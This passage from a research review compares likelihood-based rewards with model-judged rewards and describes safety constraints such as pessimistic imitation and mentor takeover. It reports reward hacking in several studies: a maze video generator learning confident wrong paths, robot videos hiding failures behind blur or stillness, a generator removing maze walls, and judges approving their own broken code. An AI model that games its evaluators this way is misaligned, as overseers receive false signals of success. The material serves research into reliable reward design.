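Cohen and colleagues propose a different trusted model, the imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). It keeps a set of plausible models of the person it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person to choose the action.

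Suppose two models are equally plausible:

| | Left | Right | Stop | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | – |
| Second model | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | – |
| Bayesian average | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.10 | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

If the first model is true, the person never stops. The average still gives stopping a 10% probability, which an agent could exploit, but the pessimistic imitator gives stopping zero probability.

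The guarantee follows in one step. As long as the true model $\mu$ is in the plausible set, the pessimistic imitator $\nu_\alpha$ never gives an action more probability than the person does, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert \nu_\alpha) \ge \mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert \mu).$$

Any agent that stays within its limit for the imitator also stays within it for the person. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how implausible a model must be before the imitator drops it. The imitator never drops the true model with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w(\mu)$, where $w(\mu)$ is that model's initial weight.

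The method requires someone to answer the imitator's requests for help. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that these requests become rarer over time, in the sense that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum. They tested the method on a toy problem in which a travel agent picks restaurants for three fussy clients, with about 530,000 possible models of the agent and $\alpha$ set to $10^{-14}$. In 20 runs, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run, or in about 4% of recommendations, and no client quit. For this problem, with equal initial weights, their formula guarantees only that the sum of cubes stays below about $10^{50}$. The method can therefore work far better than this bound guarantees, but the bound is too loose to be of much use in predicting how much help a real system would need.

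A harder problem is that the set of models has to include one that describes the person exactly, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda admit is often unrealistic. Designers also have to choose $\alpha$ without knowing $w(\mu)$, and nobody knows how to compute a good approximation for a large language model. A group of separately trained models could stand in for the plausible set, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the group might not include the model that matters.

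Requiring an agent's behavior to stay likely under a trusted model would limit what the agent can achieve, even if the constraint worked perfectly. A commenter on a LessWrong post by Cohen, Hutter and colleagues argues that people can judge results far beyond what they could achieve themselves. Someone might reward an AI for curing malaria even if the cure took steps that no human would think of. Cohen and colleagues accept that the constraint could hold back superhuman performance, and aim for an agent that is decently superhuman but not catastrophic.

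Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, drop the requirement that the agent resemble a person. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but their agent initially believes that a reward of $-L$ is also possible, where $L$ is large. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying something new and a lot to lose. Whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes over. With $L = 100$, a 2% chance of getting −100 from then on is enough for the mentor to take over, even if the agent otherwise expects the maximum reward.

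They prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor, and that certain simple events never happen while the agent is choosing its own actions unless a mentor has already caused them. Like Solomonoff induction, the ideal agent is impossible to compute. The mentors also take over at random times so that the agent can learn from them, and under the schedule in the proof, this becomes rarer only slowly. With a discount factor of 0.99, mentors would still be in control about 70% of the time after a million steps, and about 4% after a trillion.

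## How do rewards judged by a model differ from likelihood rewards?

A judge can in principle reward good behaviour that a likelihood reward would penalise for being unusual. But judges also tend to give higher scores to text that is more predictable to them, and they often approve outputs that only look right. Agents trained on their scores have learned to produce failures that look like successes and, in some cases, videos in which hardly anything moves.

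### Judges prefer text they find predictable

A language model learns mostly by predicting text, so its judgments of quality may partly measure likelihood. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this with 33,000 conversations in which people had compared answers from two different models. They computed each answer's perplexity under the judge, grouped the pairs by the difference, and counted how often the judge and the people chose each answer. Four of the six open models favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, as did all the newer Llama models they added.

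The comparison with people matters because good answers may also be easier to predict. If that fully explained the model's preference for predictable answers, people would prefer them just as strongly.

At the same difference in perplexity, most of the judges chose their own answers about as often as other models' answers. Wataoka and colleagues therefore suggest that when judges seem to prefer their own writing, they really prefer familiar writing. But they could not check this for GPT-4, the judge with the strongest self-preference, because its perplexities were not available. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's answer.

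Later work suggests that perplexity explains only part of a judge's preferences. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) had models choose between right and wrong answers to exam questions, sometimes in different languages. For one judge, M-Prometheus-14B, the correlation between its preference and the difference in log perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, which accounts for 9% to 16% of the variation. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge was also more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one. These were short exam answers, so the correlation may differ for long responses in a single language.

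Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied judges that check one requirement at a time. They divided the rate at which a judge wrongly approves its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly approves those of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. If familiarity fully explained self-preference, the ratio should be about 1 when all the outputs are equally familiar. Among the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity, it was 1.48 for programming problems, 1.03 for medical conversations and 0.94 for following instructions. So perplexity doesn't explain the programming result, though it might explain most of the other two.

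Whether judges recognize their own work also seems to matter. On the programming problems, the ratio was 1.88 when judges correctly identified the code as their own and 0.72 when they did not.

Models that judge image captions also favour their own. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models caption 4,500 images and score one another's captions. After adjusting for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's captions, they found that all 12 favoured their own. They suggest that likelihood is the reason, but the study began with this hypothesis and did not isolate the effect of likelihood.

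### A small bias can have a large effect

Even a slight preference for likely text can matter, because training amplifies it. Suppose a judge's score is the true quality $Q$ plus a small multiple $\alpha$ of the log-probability, and the policy has a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ towards a reference model. If the judge and the reference model agree on what is likely, the formula for the optimal policy gives

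$$q(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{(Q(y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))/\beta} = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\,e^{Q(y)/\beta}.$$

For the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, if heads and tails are equally good and $\alpha = 0.01$, the judge scores heads only 0.004 higher than tails. On a scale from 0 to 1, that difference is too small to notice in a single verdict.

| Weight β on the KL penalty | Exponent on the reference model | Probability of heads |
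|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 61% |
| 0.01 | 2 | 69% |
| 0.001 | 11 | 99% |

A policy trained on this judge with a weak penalty would lose nearly all its variety, much as it would with a likelihood reward. Unlike a likelihood reward, though, a judge can still reject a bad output however likely it is. The likelihood part of its score mainly affects the ranking of outputs that the judge otherwise rates about equally.

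### Judges can approve any number of outputs

Probabilities add up to one, so at most 100 outputs can each have a probability of 1% or more. A density model that gives too much probability to some outputs must give too little to others. A judge's scores don't have to add up to a fixed total, so it can give the highest score to every output of a certain kind, even a kind it has never seen. This is true even when the score is the probability of the word "Yes", because the judge divides probability among its possible replies to each output, not among the outputs.

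False approvals do the most damage on hard tasks. Suppose a judge approves 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. If a model is right half the time, 95% of its approved answers are correct, but if it is right 1% of the time, only 16% are, and most of the answers that training reinforces are wrong. Training also favours the kinds of mistake the judge misses, so the 5% false approval rate will probably rise.

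### Confident wrong turns in a maze

This seems to have happened to a video generator in *Wan-R1* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The generator receives a picture of a maze and has to produce a video of a ball rolling from the start to the goal. After training it on demonstration videos, the researchers continued with reinforcement learning and compared several rewards. For one, they asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small vision-language model, whether the video solved the maze. For the others, a program tracked the ball and compared its path with the best one.

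| Training | Followed the best path | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 33.3% | 76.4% |
| Then a vision-language judge | 11.1% | 55.6% |
| Then a rule for the exact path | 58.3% | 75.0% |
| Then rules with credit for partial progress | 61.1% | 75.0% |

Training on the judge's scores made the generator worse. It learned to show the ball moving smoothly and purposefully along the wrong path. The judge gave one video with visible glitches a perfect score and wrote that it had none. Liu and colleagues conclude that the judge responded to signs of success, such as a clearly visible ball heading somewhere, without checking the route.

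The experiments did not include a likelihood reward, but one would probably have failed differently. A density model that couldn't solve the maze would give right and wrong turns similar probabilities, so it would be a poor guide to the route. But it should penalise glitches, because nothing like them appears in the demonstrations.

The generator could also exploit the rules by removing walls from the maze to get a high score for its path, so Liu and colleagues added a reward for keeping the maze unchanged. That worked for most types of maze. But in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the measure of how well the layout stayed intact still fell from 94.1% to 73.0%, which they say needs further investigation.

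Liu and colleagues write that rewarding only an exact match gave limited improvement, but in their results it achieved most of the gain. This suggests that the judge's main problem was not the lack of a more detailed reward. The comparison covers only one small judge on one type of maze, and a larger judge might have done better.

### When a frozen judge stops making sense

A judge can also start out useful and become less so as the agent changes, and *CoRe* shows how quickly this can happen. The researchers trained a reward model on pairs of videos, one better than the other, then froze it and trained a video generator to score higher on it. The reward model takes as input the generator's compressed representation of a video, not the finished frames, so the generator can influence the score directly.

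With nothing else to restrain the generator, the reward came close to its maximum within about 20 updates. The videos began to blur around step 15, showed grid patterns by step 24 and had collapsed by step 100. The decline was slower when the generator also kept training on real videos:

| Step | Reward | Motion | Image quality | Reward model's score for real videos | Reward model's score for generated videos |
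|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 68.1 | 67.9 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| 500 | 0.67 | 54.2 | 67.1 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 27.8 | 64.2 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

The scores for real videos hardly changed, so testing the reward model only on real videos would not have revealed the problem. The generated videos had moved into a part of the reward model's internal feature space that contained almost no real ones. Only 1.3% of the videos' nearest neighbours in feature space came from the other group, whether real or generated. The reward model had learned nothing about the region the generated videos had moved into, and it gave high scores to everything there.

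Training for a higher score seems to degrade different aspects of the generator's output in different runs. In the table above, the generator had lost a fifth of its motion by step 500, while image quality was nearly intact. In another *CoRe* table, also for a fixed reward model at step 500, the motion score is almost unchanged at 67.1, while image quality has fallen to 60.0.

The loss of motion also shows that exploiting a judge doesn't always produce showy behavior. The silent teacher in Cohen and colleagues' experiment is another example, since its reward also came from a model's ratings.

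### Polished videos of robots failing

Videos of robots are harder to judge than videos of mazes, because no program can easily check whether a robot has folded a towel. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, trained generators of robot videos with two general-purpose reward models, VideoAlign and UnifiedReward-Flex. The rewards fluctuated within a narrow range and the videos hardly improved. When the researchers looked at videos with undeservedly high scores, they found four patterns:

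- Blur, shadows or objects in front of the camera hid the mistake.
- The robot barely moved, so little could go wrong.
- The background had become simpler.
- The robot appeared to do the task but broke the laws of physics.

A likelihood reward would probably also lead to a robot that barely moves in front of a simple background. The other two patterns are more typical of judges, because they depend on the judge filling in what isn't visible or failing to detect something impossible.

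Li and colleagues then collected 60 clips that deserved no reward and 20 that showed real progress. Both reward models gave positive scores to all 60 clips that deserved no reward. Two general models did only a little better when asked to score the clips directly. Doubao 2.1 Pro gave positive scores to 50 of the 60, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to 57.

The researchers' own system describes the video before it receives the task, so that it is less likely to mistake the intended behaviour for the actual behaviour. It then lists the task's requirements, rechecks doubtful frames and tracks how objects move. These steps made its explanations more accurate but still left 48 false approvals with Doubao and 51 with Qwen. Those numbers fell to 0 and 3 only when the researchers added a rule that sets the reward to zero if the evidence shows failure or is too unclear to show success.

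The scoring formula explains why the rule matters so much. If $T$, $P$ and $V$ are scores for the task, the physics and the picture, the reward before the rule applies is

$$(0.7\,T + 0.2\,P + 0.1\,V)(0.5 + 0.5\,P).$$

Without the rule, a robot that fails completely in a flawless video ($T = 0$, $P = V = 1$) would earn 0.30, while a robot that makes partial progress in a clear video with major physical defects ($T = 0.45$, $P = 0.25$, $V = 1$) would earn 0.29. Training would therefore favour the robot that fails completely.

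These results probably make the system look better than it is. An automatic process, rather than people, labeled the clips, and the researchers used the same clips to improve the system over 16 versions. A positive score for a failed attempt is sometimes harmless, because a bonus that every attempt at a task receives cancels out. It does harm when the failure scores higher than real progress, or when every attempt fails and training reinforces the one that looks best.

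When Li and colleagues trained three generators with the full system, accuracy on a robotics benchmark rose by 0.8 to 3.1 percentage points. The gain is modest given how many fewer false approvals the judge makes.

### A language judge approves its own broken code

When a language judge evaluates programs, researchers can measure exactly how often it is wrong by running them. Pombal and colleagues gave judges a program and a test, asked whether the program would pass, and compared the verdicts with the actual results. They used 5,685 tests for 177 problems, and the same 12 models wrote and judged the programs.

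GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, but it was 20 times as likely to wrongly approve a failed test for its own program as for an unrelated model's. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Qwen3-235B showed no clear self-preference.

GPT-5's ratio may be partly due to subtler bugs, since better programmers tend to make mistakes that are harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 only with gpt-oss-120b, a model of similar ability, the ratio fell to 5.5. On tests that both models' programs had failed, it was 7.1. So bug difficulty explains only part of the effect.

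High average accuracy can therefore hide a weakness on the outputs that matter for training. If a model learns from the verdicts of its own copy, most of the outputs judged will be the kind that the copy overrates. Pombal and colleagues expect this self-preference to speed up reward exploitation, but they did not test this by training a model on the verdicts.

### Judges that vote on specific questions

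The best evidence for judges comes from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations*. They trained language models to write code that animates a physical scene, such as a ball rolling off a ramp and bouncing. A program runs the code and records a video. Three vision-language models then answer four to 12 yes-or-no questions about the video, such as whether the ball slows down, and the majority decides. In the main version, the language model gets a reward of 1 if every answer is yes and 0 otherwise.

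For the final test, Wang and colleagues used a fourth judge that was not used in training. A 7-billion-parameter model passed 4.4% of the time after supervised learning and 11.1% after reinforcement learning. People agreed with the automatic verdicts 88.2% of the time before reinforcement learning and 88.7% afterwards. The researchers found no clear evidence of reward exploitation.

The high agreement figures don't show that the animations the judge approved deserved to pass. If people passed about 11% of the animations, a judge that rejected every one would agree with them about 89% of the time. To check the judge's approvals, we would need to know what share of those animations people also approved.

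The separate test judge provides better evidence, because a trick that works on three particular models may not work on a fourth. But judges make some of the same mistakes. In Pombal and colleagues' experiments, judges from five model families tended to approve the same failed outputs more often than chance would predict. Combining the judges' votes reduced self-preference but didn't remove it.

Wang and colleagues also tried a language model as the judge, which read the code without running it. The reward from this judge rose steadily during training and was at least as high as the reward from the video judges, but the resulting model made worse animations. They think the judge approved code that looked right but didn't run or showed the wrong motion. Training on the language judge's errors seems to have hurt the result here, unlike in the unit-test experiment, though they don't report how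 often the judge was wrong.

The video judges had two advantages over the single judge in the maze experiment. They answered specific questions about visible events, and a failed program automatically received no reward. A model could still exploit this reward, but it would have to satisfy every question at once, which is harder than looking generally successful.

### Does retraining the judge help?

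When an agent starts producing outputs that a judge can no longer score reliably, an obvious remedy is to keep training the judge on the agent's latest outputs. *CoRe* tested this by updating the reward model several times for every update of the generator. The reward model learned to score real videos above generated ones.

At first this worked well, and the motion score rose from 68 to between 84 and 90. Then it fell below 20, by step 450 with a high learning rate and by step 750 with a lower one. The videos had become almost static, which raised their scores for consistency between frames. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the general danger as a judge and a policy adapting to each other until they settle on shared blind spots.

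The full version of *CoRe* adds several restraints. The generator only has to match the score of a corresponding real video, and a separate term keeps its videos close to the real ones in the reward model's feature space. The reward model is also given real videos of poor quality, such as static ones, so that it can't succeed just by recognising which videos are real. With these changes, the motion score was still above 80 at step 600.

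That is promising, but it doesn't show that the collapse won't happen later. At the lower learning rate, the version without these restraints still had a motion score of 78 at step 400 but had collapsed by the next measurement, at step 750. A run that ends at step 600 may have stopped too early to show a collapse.

With these restraints, the generator also gains no further reward once it matches a real video, so the method no longer encourages it to do better than the examples. The method is then close to imitation with a discriminator, and it needs real videos for the same reason that imitation needs demonstrations.

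When the agent changes, the second density model in Jaegle and colleagues' method can be updated using only the agent's own behaviour, without labels. Correcting a judge also requires finding out whether the new behaviour is good. *CoRe* avoids that work by assuming that real videos are better than generated ones, which would be a bad assumption for an agent meant to surpass its examples.

### Comparing the two on the same task

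Two experiments from earlier sections come close to comparing the two kinds of reward directly. On exam questions, VeriFree's likelihood reward did slightly better than having a second model check the answers. In robotics, *TOPReward* worked better when judging whether the task was complete than when scoring the probability of the instruction.

The two experiments had opposite results, perhaps because the likelihood measured different things. A short exam answer has few correct wordings, so its probability mostly reflects whether the model has found the answer. An instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf" can be worded in many ways, and its probability depends little on whether the robot succeeded. Neither experiment compares a judge with the kind of density model that VIPER uses, which scores the behaviour itself.

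The table compares that kind of density model with a judge, based on the separate experiments in this and earlier sections.

| | Likelihood under a model of demonstrations | Model-judged reward |
|---|---|---|
| What designers must supply | Examples of good behaviour | Criteria, and a model that can check them |
| Good but unusual behaviour | Low reward | High reward, if the judge recognises it |
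| A mistake that is common in the demonstrations | High reward | Low reward, if the judge notices it |
| Behaviour that earns undeserved reward | Stillness, repetition, empty output | Confident errors and hidden mistakes, but also stillness |
| Effect of retraining on the agent's behaviour | Can restore variety, but keeps the expert model's errors | Can correct known errors, but may create new ones |

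A judge isn't necessarily easier to set up than a density model. It needs no demonstrations, but it does need sufficiently specific criteria. Wang and colleagues generated their questions automatically, and when they checked 50 examples from the reinforcement learning data by hand, only 80% met their standards. The common problems were ambiguous descriptions and questions that left out part of the motion, and an agent can't learn to get a part right if no question covers it.

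Exploits of a likelihood reward are also easier to notice than exploits of a judge. Anyone who watches a robot stand still for a minute can see that something is wrong, but a ball that rolls smoothly to the goal by the wrong route looks like success unless the viewer solves the maze. A quick look at some samples may therefore be enough to catch the worst failures of a likelihood reward, while training on a judge needs an independent check, such as running the code or tracking the ball.

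Designers can also combine the two without adding their scores. Li and colleagues' system uses a model to measure how surprising each video is, but only to decide whether to look at the video again, so a generator can't earn reward directly by being predictable. Removing this check from the full system raised false approvals from 0 to 5 out of 60 with Doubao and from 3 to 4 with Qwen. But adding the check before introducing the rule about failed tasks slightly increased false approvals with both models. In these tests, the check didn't make a lenient judge strict, though it may help a judge that is already strict.
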